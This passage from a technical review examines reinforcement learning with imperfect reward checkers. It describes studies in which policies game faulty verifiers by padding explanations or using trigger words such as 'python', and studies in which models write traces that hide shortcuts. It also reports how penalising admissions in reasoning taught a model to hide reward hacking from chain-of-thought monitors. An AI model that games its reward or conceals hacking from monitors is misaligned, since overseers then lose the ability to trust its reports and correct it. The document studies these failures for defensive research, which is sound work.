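where s is the selection error on the training data and u is the share of updates that had a signal. The constant β is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the measured damage was 0.20. A pessimistic checker with the same s and u would be expected to do damage of 0.09.

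The formula cannot hold when u is small. A run with no usable updates would stay at 0.731, which is 0.140 below the exact runs, but the formula predicts no damage. This probably explains the formula's largest error among the optimistic checkers. It predicts damage of 0.07 for the outcome-only run, which ended 0.158 below the exact runs, mostly because it failed to improve.

Adding 0.3 to every score would make each of the pessimistic checkers optimistic without changing any advantage, so optimism on average cannot by itself explain the greater damage. The preprint's explanation is that an optimistic checker that ranks badly rewards some poor behaviour that the policy can adopt, so the policy moves towards it, while a pessimistic checker marks down good behaviour and wastes signal. The data do not isolate this mechanism, because four of the seven runs with pessimistic checkers used random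 noise and the other three did little or no harm. The two values of β may therefore reflect the difference between consistent and random errors as much as that between optimism and pessimism.

### What a second implementation reproduced

Arunkumar V and colleagues repeated the experiment on different software and hardware and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and the policy always cited more features than the corresponding policy trained with the exact reward. The recall-only checker did more damage than the sufficiency checker under the same settings (0.122 against 0.083). Checkers that mostly preserved the ranking again did little or no harm.

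The size of the damage did not replicate. In the ten new runs, the sufficiency checker reduced true reward by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. For the first of these runs, the original formula predicted a reduction of 0.311, but the measured reduction was 0.084. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable parameters did not explain the gap. A new fit again gave optimistic checkers the larger constant (0.565 against 0.175), but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two constants was 1.0 to 10.5. The result can be used to rank risks but not to predict how much a given checker will reduce true reward.

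The damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087 when Phi-3.5-mini was given more training on example explanations before reinforcement learning. The preprint concludes that a policy needs a certain level of competence to hack the checker. That is plausible, but the difference of 0.070 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it could be due to chance.

A test on real access policies showed that the true reward, though computed exactly by a program, can weigh precision and recall in a way its designers would not want. The team converted 14 public access policies into the same form and kept five of them for testing. The model that had learned to pad had the highest average F1 on these, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained with the exact reward, although the differences were within the margin of error. If k of n features matter and together form the only minimal reason, citing all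 n gives F1 = 2k/(n + k). That is 0.46 with three relevant features out of ten, but 0.67 with two out of four. Some of the real access policies have only three to five features, so padding lowers F1 much less on them.

Training on the real access policies was uninformative because the task was too easy. Even the run with the exact checker had no signal in 85 of its 150 updates. All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, all the tasks involved explaining access decisions, and several of the original results come from single runs. The program that extracts cited features also defines the ground truth, and its output was checked by a language model, not by people.

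### Errors that depend on what the policy writes

Arithmetic also has a true reward that is easy to compute. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems after training.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
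|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors had modest effects, even at a rate of 50%. Systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, ranged from almost harmless to disastrous. When the errors were triggered by a formula marker, the policy learned to avoid the marker and then improved as usual. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen recovered by answering in Chinese.

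The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of writing. "Certainly" typically opened a normal worked solution. Once the policy had learned to use it, nearly every response earned full marks whether its answer was right or wrong, so training stalled at a mediocre level. To include "python", the policy wrote program code and made up the program's output, so it unlearned the arithmetic as it learned to use the word.

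Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. Suppose one response in a group of four is right, and one of the three wrong ones contains "python". With a perfect checker, the right response has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the conditional advantage of "python" in this group is −0.58. The faulty checker gives a reward of 1 to both the right response and the one with "python", and 0 to the other two, so training reinforces the first two equally. Once every response contains the word, all the rewards are equal and training no longer corrects the policy.

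They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, to see how the phrase's original frequency and its conditional advantage affected the result. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase that earns full reward | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
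| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first two phrases are about equally associated with wrong answers, but only the common one destroyed performance. The policy wrote "let me verify" too rarely for the false reward to outweigh the advantage of right answers, and the phrase disappeared during training. A phrase that tends to appear with right answers can spread even if it starts out rare, because training reinforces it along with those answers.

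The same checker can therefore be dangerous for one policy and harmless for another. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so its results resembled those with a perfect checker. An error also has to be rewarded consistently for policies to exploit it. When "python" was wrongly rewarded only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting it.

A checker with a lower error rate was not always safer. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one. When it was changed to accept only wrong answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. Errors on both sides still train the policy toward the right value, while errors on one side probably teach it to overshoot or undershoot.

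### Random errors and the case for tolerance

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report more reassuring results. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with probability p, inverted every pass/fail unit test result for every response in a group. Up to p = 0.2, the average test score late in training stayed within 1 point of the score with correct results, and at 0.3 it was 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At p = 0.2, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

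Inverting a whole group is a mild kind of error for GRPO. It turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses every advantage exactly. If A is the correct advantage, the average over many such groups is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, the policy still moves in the right direction on average, but only 60% as strongly. A fixed penalty for responses without a code block slightly complicates the formula. Errors that affect responses separately change the order within a group, and they did more harm. At a 10% error rate, inverting whole groups gave a final score of 0.883, about the same as the 0.884 with correct results. Inverting all the tests for individual responses gave 0.863, and inverting individual tests gave 0.852, with two runs each.

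Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the policy met a problem, so the policy could not learn a consistent pattern from them. When they replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869.

Researchers disagree about whether false negatives (rejecting right answers) or false positives (accepting wrong ones) do more harm when they occur at random. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, conclude that false negatives are worse. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, once for each combination of error rates and number of responses per question. For the larger model, the final accuracy roughly follows

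0.508 + 0.565x + 0.577p − 0.936x² − 1.052p² − 1.978xp + 0.0344 log₂ r,

where x is the false positive rate, p the false negative rate and r the number of responses per question. They read this as evidence that false negatives always hurt, while a false positive rate of about 0.3 helps. But the formula treats the two errors almost alike. Without false negatives, a false positive rate of 0.3 raises the predicted accuracy by 0.085. Without false positives, a false negative rate of 0.27 raises it by 0.079. With only one run per setting, both apparent benefits could be artefacts of the fit. For the smaller model, the order is reversed: a false positive rate of 0.5 lowers the predicted final accuracy by 0.14, and a false negative rate of 0.5 lowers it by 0.10.

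The advantage gap of Rad and colleagues, J/σ, may explain the reversal. If the policy is right 20% of the time, a false positive rate of 0.3 reduces the gap between right and wrong answers to 1.41, while a false negative rate of 0.3 reduces it only to 2.02. If the policy is right 80% of the time, the false positives reduce it to 2.02 and the false negatives to 1.41. False positives should therefore matter more when most answers are wrong, and false negatives when most are right. The fitted accuracies with a perfect checker and eight responses per question are consistent with this, at 0.40 for the smaller model and 0.61 for the larger one. The coding experiments of Rad and colleagues are also consistent with it. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in those experiments was 20.8% with correct rewards and that, with J held at 0.3, it fell to 14.6% when false positives dominated and 16.0% when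 false negatives did. However, none of these experiments was designed to test the explanation, and the differences are small.

Sampling more responses per question recovers part of the accuracy lost to checker errors. According to the formula, going from 8 to 32 responses adds 0.07 to the larger model's accuracy. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stress that the gap between good and bad checkers remained. In their appendix, however, the larger model did better with both error rates at 0.3 and 64 responses than with a perfect checker and 4 responses.

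### Why some errors spread

The findings that training can tolerate checker errors and that it can collapse are compatible because they concern different errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's structure matters more than its rate, especially whether the policy can produce the text that triggers it. Plesner's and Mitsuhashi's models could not make random errors more likely by changing what they wrote. The models that Egashira and Arunkumar V trained could earn an undeserved reward at any time by writing "python" or citing more features.

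Some checker errors are consistent but tied to particular problems, which makes them hard for a policy to learn from. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi report that training reward was 8.37 points higher with weak unit tests than with stronger ones, but accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow over 800 updates, and the weak tests rewarded bugs that the policy would have written anyway.

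A rule checker's errors are not random, except for those in the labels it started with, so experiments with random noise provide little evidence about its safety. A single wrong reference label for a clinical trial resembles a weak unit test, because it affects only the responses about that trial. If many labels are wrong in the same direction, for instance because a language model wrote them to justify low-risk verdicts, the policy can learn the pattern and apply it to other trials.

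An audit of selection error can detect such patterns only if its test cases include them. The sufficiency checker had a high selection error because the auditors included padded explanations. It would have looked much safer if they had used only complete and partial ones. An audit of the arithmetic checker would likewise have missed the "python" error unless the auditors had thought of the word or collected enough responses that contained it. Egashira and colleagues drew 10,240 responses from the untrained model to measure how common each phrase was and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Developers who can establish the true reward for a sample of responses can similarly search it for features that the checker rewards and that accompany poor reasoning. They would need to repeat the search during training, since the policy may start producing features that were too rare to appear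 in the first sample.

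## Traces that pass every check without showing how the answer was reached

Even an error-free checker can score only the text a policy writes. If the policy reaches an answer one way and then writes different but true steps to support it, the checker cannot detect the mismatch.

### True steps, supporting steps and steps the model used

A trace explains its answer if its steps are true, the answer follows from them, and the model used them to reach the answer. In the Crohn's disease example, the slipped trace has true steps that do not support its answer, and the failed trace's answer follows from a false step. The sound trace meets the first two conditions, but the model may have guessed "low" first and filled in the labels to match.

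Rule checks test whether steps are true, to the extent that the reference labels are right. Coherence measures whether the answer follows from the policy's own labels, and the best policy of Pronesti and colleagues scored 89.5% on it. A logic checker can test both at once. None of these checks tests whether the model used the steps to reach its answer. A policy that works backwards from its answer to the labels would be just as coherent as one that follows the decision logic, although Pronesti and colleagues take high coherence as a sign that their policies follow that logic faithfully.

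How the model arrived at its labels makes little difference if a reviewer compares every label with the trial report. But a reviewer who relies on the trace to avoid reading the report has no reference labels to check the model's labels against. If the model derives its labels from its answer, a wrong answer will come with wrong labels that support it, and the trace will look as orderly as a correct one. Labels worked out independently would sometimes conflict with a wrong answer and so warn the reviewer.

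### The unscored text between the labels

The VPRM checker skips the free text that the policy writes between each step name and its label. The reference traces contain a written rationale for each label, but training does not use these rationales. For the Crohn's disease trial, the rationale for "unpredictable" mentions sealed, opaque envelopes. A policy could instead write that the investigators tossed a coin, or write nothing, and earn the same credit for the label.

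The preprint's abstract reports gains in "evidence grounding", but none of its measures compares the free text with the trial report.

The order of the text does not show what the answer depended on, either. A language model computes each token from everything before it, so when it writes the risk level, it can use the report directly as well as its labels. It may also have represented a likely risk level internally before writing the first label.

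The decision tree for randomisation offers an easy way to look for labels that a policy has derived from its answer. An answer of "low" determines all four labels, while "high" and "moderate" each allow several combinations. If a policy's labels were accurate for low-risk trials but much less accurate for the others, even when it got the risk level right, that would suggest it was choosing labels to fit its answer.

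### Changing a step to see whether the answer moves

To test directly whether a model uses a step to reach its answer, researchers change the step and see whether the answer changes. They cut off a finished trace before the answer, change one label and the text that explains it, and have the model complete the trace. They repeat this several times because the model's output varies.

With a decision tree, they know in advance what the new answer should be. For the sound trace about the Crohn's disease trial, every change to a single label should move the answer away from "low":

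| Changed label | Risk level from the tree |
|---|---|
| "reported" becomes "not_reported" | Moderate |
| "random" becomes "non_random" | High |
| "unpredictable" becomes "predictable" | Moderate |
| "none" becomes "likely" (baseline imbalance) | High |

Among the tree's 16 combinations of labels, 32 pairs differ in just one label. The risk level differs within 12 of these pairs and is the same within the other 20, which can serve as controls. If a model's answer also changes within those 20, the model is reacting to the changed label itself and not following the rule.

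Pronesti and colleagues report no test of this kind. Kim and colleagues ran one on chess traces. Altering the win rates in the traces changed the final move far more often after training with step checks than after training on outcomes alone.

An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret. The model may be ignoring its labels, or it may have noticed that the altered label contradicts the report, which is still in the prompt. Editing the report as well as the label helps to separate these explanations. In this invented example, the edited report describes a trial that assigned patients alternately, and the table gives the share of answers that are "high":

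| | Label "random" | Label "non_random" |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 5% | 30% |
| Edited report | 75% | 95% |

Changing only the label raises the share by 20 to 25 points, while changing only the report raises it by 65 to 70. This model's answer therefore depends mainly on the report and only a little on the label that is supposed to explain it. If the answer depended only on the label, the two rows would be identical.

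Such a model may still be accurate, and reading the report directly could even protect it from its own mistakes, but its labels would be a poor way to predict what it will do with the next trial.

### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach correct answers to science problems by an unacceptable route. They call a solution hacked if the answer is right but the model replaced an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from memory or trying numbers until one fits. The same technique can be acceptable elsewhere, as when a solution tries every possible candidate.

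Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Ren and colleagues used these labels to develop a panel of three language models, which then judged 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The panel saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

It flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert-written questions. The textbook figure comes only from strong models, while the other two include weaker ones. With only the strongest version from each model family, the share still rises steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%. Among answers that counted as correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference.

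Ren and colleagues describe all these rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that the experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But the balance depends on how common hacks are. If h is the true share of hacked solutions, the panel flags

0.61h + 0.17(1 − h).

The panel would flag a larger share of solutions than the share actually hacked, h, whenever h is below about 30%. For example, if 10% of solutions were hacked, it would flag 21%. Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had flagged shares below 17%, which would be nearly impossible if the false-alarm rate were the same for every set of solutions, so the error rates evidently vary between sets. The rates for the strongest models could be too high or too low.

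The expert labels are also uncertain, since only one expert labelled each solution. The panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time, while calling every solution clean would have matched them about 65% of the time.

A hacked solution can have true steps and a supported answer. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer. The steps are also true, and the model presumably used them to reach the answer.

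Other hacks do leave the answer unsupported. In chemistry, 60% of them consisted of naming a plausible answer, often from memory, and checking it against the given facts without ruling out alternatives. Each check can be correct, so such a solution may get past a checker that looks for errors step by step, as Ren and colleagues observe.

The panel could detect a shortcut only if the solution revealed it. Some solutions did so openly. In one, the model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer. If a model guessed the answer and then wrote a clean derivation, the panel would find no shortcut. The study therefore counts only visible shortcuts, and any hidden ones would be additional.

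### What a log of actions can reveal

When a model has to fetch its evidence, a log of its actions provides a record of what it did that does not depend on its own account. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about real, de-identified hospital records, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The agents retrieved records, ran calculations and consulted medical policies through tools that logged every action. They could answer "yes", "no" or "undecidable", the last for cases where data were missing or the medical evidence was ambiguous.

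Each case had a rubric listing what the agent had to do and what it must not do. Ordinary accuracy counts all correct verdicts, while defect-free accuracy counts only those where the agent did nothing the rubric prohibited during its investigation.

Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Defect-free accuracy was between 4.8 and 14.8 points lower, and the systems ranked differently on it. For the worst-affected system, about one correct verdict in five involved a prohibited shortcut. For the least affected, the share must have been about 6% or 7%, given the range of accuracies. The reference verdicts are open to dispute because they came from a group of language models, which the team calibrated against clinicians' reviews of a sample.

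If the log shows that an agent never opened the laboratory results, the agent cannot have based its verdict on them, whatever it writes. But a log showing that it opened them does not prove that it used them, because it may still have decided on other grounds. The clinical-trial policy of Pronesti and colleagues receives the whole report in its prompt, so there is no log of what it consulted.

### When training penalises an admission

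Developers also read traces to check whether a model is cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a language model that read a coding agent's traces detected reward hacking much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. They warned that training pressure on traces could teach models to hide reward hacking.

Google has measured such an effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during that run. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

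During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

The 61% measures how often certain terms appeared, not how many hacks the model disclosed. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open. If the total grew by 26%, in line with the solution features, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones fell by about a tenth. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that hacking had declined sharply, when it had probably increased.

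Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Does the warning apply to rule checks?

One view is that any reward that depends on the trace, including one based on rule checks, teaches the policy how to present its reasoning. The opposing view is that rewarding true and checkable claims is quite different from punishing admissions.

GRPO's arithmetic shows why punishing admissions of cheating is harmful. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a programming task. One solves the problem, two cheat the tests, and one fails. A response earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 0.5 if its trace mentions cheating.

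| Response | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Cheats silently | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Fails | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.51 |

The penalty discourages cheating that is visible in the trace, but it also makes training reinforce hidden cheating more strongly, now as much as it reinforces a genuine solution.

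The best argument for treating rule checks differently is that the clinical-trial checker creates no such incentive. It scores a policy on facts about the trial, not on what the policy discloses about itself. A policy could write that it is guessing "low" from the polished methods section, and if its four labels were correct, it would earn as much as a policy that had read the report carefully.

But not punishing candour does not by itself encourage careful reading. Wang and colleagues argue that every scorer compresses what its designers care about into a simpler measure, so different behaviours receive the same score and training favours whichever is easiest. Their argument concerns outcome rewards, but it applies equally to whatever a step checker leaves unscored. If a model earns the same reward for reading carefully as for filling in labels to fit an answer, the reward gives it no incentive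 to read carefully.

Required labels also push the policy toward unsupported claims, because the VPRM format has no label for "I did not check". Better labels might not be enough to fix this. The agents in CliniCARE-Bench could answer that a case was undecidable, but all 16 erred more often by giving a definite verdict when they should have deferred than by deferring when they should have decided.

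Some rule checks punish a model for admitting an improper influence. The exact checker for access policies, for example, discourages padding by subtracting credit for irrelevant reasons. Suppose a model decides whether to block a request, and three features form the only minimal sufficient reason for the decision, but the model is also influenced by the user's role, which the policy makes irrelevant. An honest explanation cites all four influences, so its precision is 0.75, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.86. If the model leaves out the role, its F1 score is 1. The rule therefore also rewards the model for concealing an improper influence. This conflict did not arise in the experiments of Arunkumar V and colleagues, because their prompts supplied the decision and the model only had to explain it.

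The risk of concealment therefore depends on what a check penalizes. Checking facts about a trial or a chess position creates little incentive for the model to hide anything, but checking its stated reasons for its own decision can create one, even when a deterministic program does the checking.

An experiment could measure how much concealment rule checks cause. Researchers could plant a misleading cue in the training data, such as a harmless phrase that appears mostly in reports of low-risk trials. They would then train copies of the same model with outcome rewards alone, with added label rewards, and with a penalty for mentioning the cue. They would insert and remove the phrase in new reports to find the answers that depend on it. Finally, they would compare the models by the share of those answers whose traces do not mention the phrase.

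If label rewards raised this share above its level under outcome rewards, the broader warning would be right. If the share stayed the same while the labels became more accurate, checking facts would look safe in this respect. Counting mentions alone would not be enough, because a model that had stopped relying on the phrase might also mention it less often.

### Attempts to change the route

Ren and colleagues tried to discourage shortcuts through prompting, without further training. One version of their prompt asks the model to state its plan before solving the problem and to mark each key step as derived or guessed. All versions let the model reply that it cannot solve the problem rigorously, because it might otherwise disguise its shortcuts.

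They tested the prompts on three strong models and hard problems from all three sciences. As the prompt became stricter, the results changed as follows:

| | Standard prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions flagged as hacked | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Correct answers | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Correct answers not flagged | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Model declines to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 came from flagged answers, which partly supports Ren and colleagues' conclusion that most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. But the other 3.4 came from answers that the panel had considered sound, so the instruction also suppressed a good deal of legitimate work. A version of the instruction that requires the model to show that its answer is the only possible one did better on competition mathematics, raising the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged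 from 51.9% to 56.2%.

The prompts and the panel draw on the same expert labels, so a model could also reduce its flagged share by writing the way the panel prefers. The rise in refusals suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

Other researchers try to reward explanations that reflect what the model used to reach its answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) give the reward model an estimate of which parts of the input influenced the answer, so that it can mark down an explanation that leaves out an important influence. In controlled settings, this made misleading explanations less common. It reverses the incentive in the access example, because omitting the user's role would now lower the model's reward. How well the approach works depends on how accurate the estimate of influence is.

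Hase and Potts (2026) use counterfactual simulation, which rewards a trace for helping a second model predict how the policy will answer altered versions of the question. For example, if a trace attributes a low-risk rating to the trial's computer-generated random sequence, the second model would predict a different rating for a version of the report in which patients were assigned to groups alternately. If the policy still answers "low", the trace was misleading and gets a lower reward. The policy can increase its reward by describing its real reasons or by changing its behaviour to match the reasons it gives. Either would make the trace more informative, but only about the kinds of alteration used in training.

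Where a decision tree exists, developers could use it instead of a second model to predict the answer. During training, they could alter a label in the middle of a trace, let the policy finish, and reward it for giving the risk level that the tree assigns to the altered labels. This would directly strengthen the link between labels and answer. It would also train the policy to continue from a label that the report contradicts, whereas a good reviewer would correct it.

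## Combining step checks with final-answer checks

Most developers who reward reasoning steps also check the final answer, and many use that check to limit the reward for the steps. Their methods differ mainly in how they treat lucky traces, which have poor steps and the right answer, and slipped traces, which have good steps and the wrong answer.

The table shows each method applied to the same group of four traces. The sound and slipped traces have a step score of 0.8, and the lucky and failed traces have 0.2. The entries are advantages, so training makes a trace more likely when its entry is positive.

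| Method | Sound (right, 0.8) | Lucky (right, 0.2) | Slipped (wrong, 0.8) | Failed (wrong, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Addition, step weight 0.5 | +1.25 | +0.67 | −0.67 | −1.25 |
| Addition, step weight 2 | +1.41 | −0.13 | +0.13 | −1.41 |
| Gating: steps count only if the answer is right | +1.35 | +0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Fallback: steps count only if every answer in the group is wrong | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
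| Centring: wrong answers compete only with each other for step credit | +1.40 | +1.10 | −0.85 | −1.15 |
| Conditional model: a learned estimate of success, no answer check | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

### Adding the two scores

Let o be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be a step score between 0 and 1. The simplest combined reward is

r = o + λs.

A wrong answer earns at most λ and a right answer earns at least 1, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one if λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, the four traces earn 1.4, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1. With λ = 2, they earn 2.6, 1.4, 1.6 and 0.4. The slipped trace now scores higher than the lucky one, so training makes the slipped trace's wrong answer more likely and the lucky trace's right answer less likely.

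A small λ limits the effect of step scores only in groups that contain a right answer. If all four answers are wrong and the step scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 whether λ is 2 or 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, cancels λ. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formula for a secondary reward that a response either earns or does not. If K of n responses earn it and none earns the main reward, each of the K has an advantage of √((n − K)/K), whatever the secondary reward's weight. If only one response in a group of eight earns it, that response has an advantage of +2.65.

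*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward, a weighted sum, was still rising at update 1,302 while accuracy on held-out problems fell. It concludes that changing the weights shifts the problem without solving it, and that the form of the reward has to change. GRPO's arithmetic supports this for groups without a right answer, but the weight does matter in groups with both right and wrong answers.

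Addition can also work well with a weight above the limit. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. A program compared each calculation in the trace with those in a reference solution. The step score was the share that matched, with a penalty for very long traces. The reward was w times the step score plus (1 − w) times the outcome.

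| Weight on steps, w | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 53.8 | 49.3 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 63.7 |

A w of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 and a w of 0.9 to λ = 9, so the best results came from weights that let wrong answers score higher than right ones. In the clinical-trial experiment, however, step rewards worked poorly without the outcome reward. A likely reason is that the last calculation in a grade-school problem usually gives the answer, so the step score there already includes an answer check.

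Training on steps alone produced the most accurate model but the fewest logically valid traces. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its traces were valid, compared with 40% after outcome-only training and 60% with w = 0.9. The abstract nevertheless reports that step-only training leads to more valid steps. The sample is small, and each setting has only one accuracy figure.

### Counting steps only when the answer is right

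Gating removes the reward for well-presented failures. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, first released as *Posterior-GRPO*, use it for programming:

r = format reward + o + (s if o = 1, otherwise 0).

Here o is 1 if the program passes every test, and s comes from a neural scorer that rates the reasoning written before the code. Without the format reward, the rewards for the four traces are 1.8, 1.2, 0 and 0.

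The slipped and failed traces now have the same advantage, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between them. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. If every answer is right, the step scores still rank the traces, which helps once outcome rewards have saturated. A faulty scorer would fully determine the ranking in these groups, but it could only reinforce traces with right answers.

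Fan and colleagues trained their scorer on pairs of reasoning texts in which a larger model had improved or damaged one text. On 219 pairs that people had checked, the scorer preferred the better text only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gating still produced a clear gain. Averaged over four programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4% before training, 54.9% after outcome-only training and 58.5% with gated step scores. In mathematics, the average over three benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, although the largest gain on any one benchmark was two more problems solved in a 30-problem competition.

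To test the gate, Fan and colleagues compared it with addition and with a soft gate, which multiplies the step score by the share of tests passed. Over the first 500 updates, both alternatives did worse on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, and addition did worst. With addition, the step reward approached its maximum within 50 updates while performance stagnated. The benchmark results measure the code independently, because they come from running it. The evidence that the reasoning improved is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples and of ratings by the scorer that supplied the reward.

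*H²R* (2026) made a similar comparison on mathematics and reported an accuracy of 45.65% with a hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the hard gate's advantage may be only two or three problems. The share of wrong answers with a high step score was 34.2% with no gate and 0% with the hard gate.

Gating also works with step scores that come from matching a reference. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, gives 0.25 for a right answer. If the answer is right, a full match with the reference steps adds at least 0.75. The steps can therefore be worth three times as much as the answer, yet a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one.

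### Falling back on steps when every answer is wrong

On hard problems, many groups contain no right answer, so the policy cannot learn from them under either outcome training or a gate. *VeriGate* (May 2026) uses step scores only in these groups. In a mixed group such as the one in the table, it is identical to outcome-only GRPO. It also does not use step scores when every answer is right, on the grounds that the policy has already solved the problem. It therefore does not discourage lucky traces. Its main purpose is to help the policy start solving problems it currently fails.

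In an all-wrong group, each step receives credit for itself and everything after it. If a trace has S steps with scores r₁ to r_S, then

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

Aⱼ = (cⱼ − mean of all c in the group) / (standard deviation of all c in the group).

*VeriGate* proves that the advantages do not change if a policy shifts or rescales every c in the group by the same amount, and presents this as protection against hacking. The proof does not cover changes that affect traces unequally, such as padding. For example, if one wrong trace has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.5, the first step has an advantage of +1.72 in the longer trace and −0.16 in the shorter one.

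The fallback also relies entirely on a scorer where it is least reliable. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model produced all-wrong groups on 41.7% of the problems in MATH and 79.2% of those in a harder set. In the same preprint's plots, the step scores of right and wrong answers overlap far more on the harder problems.

*VeriGate* outscored outcome-only GRPO by an average of 3.0 points across six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model (27.8% versus 24.8%), and by 1.6 points for the larger one. The abstract's figures of 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, which weight low-scoring benchmarks heavily. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark, AMC. On the other five, Dr. GRPO, an outcome-only variant, averaged 28.8%, one point more than *VeriGate*.

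The evidence for the gate itself is stronger. The smaller model averaged 10.0% when the product of the step scores was the whole reward and 26.7% when the same product was used as a fallback.

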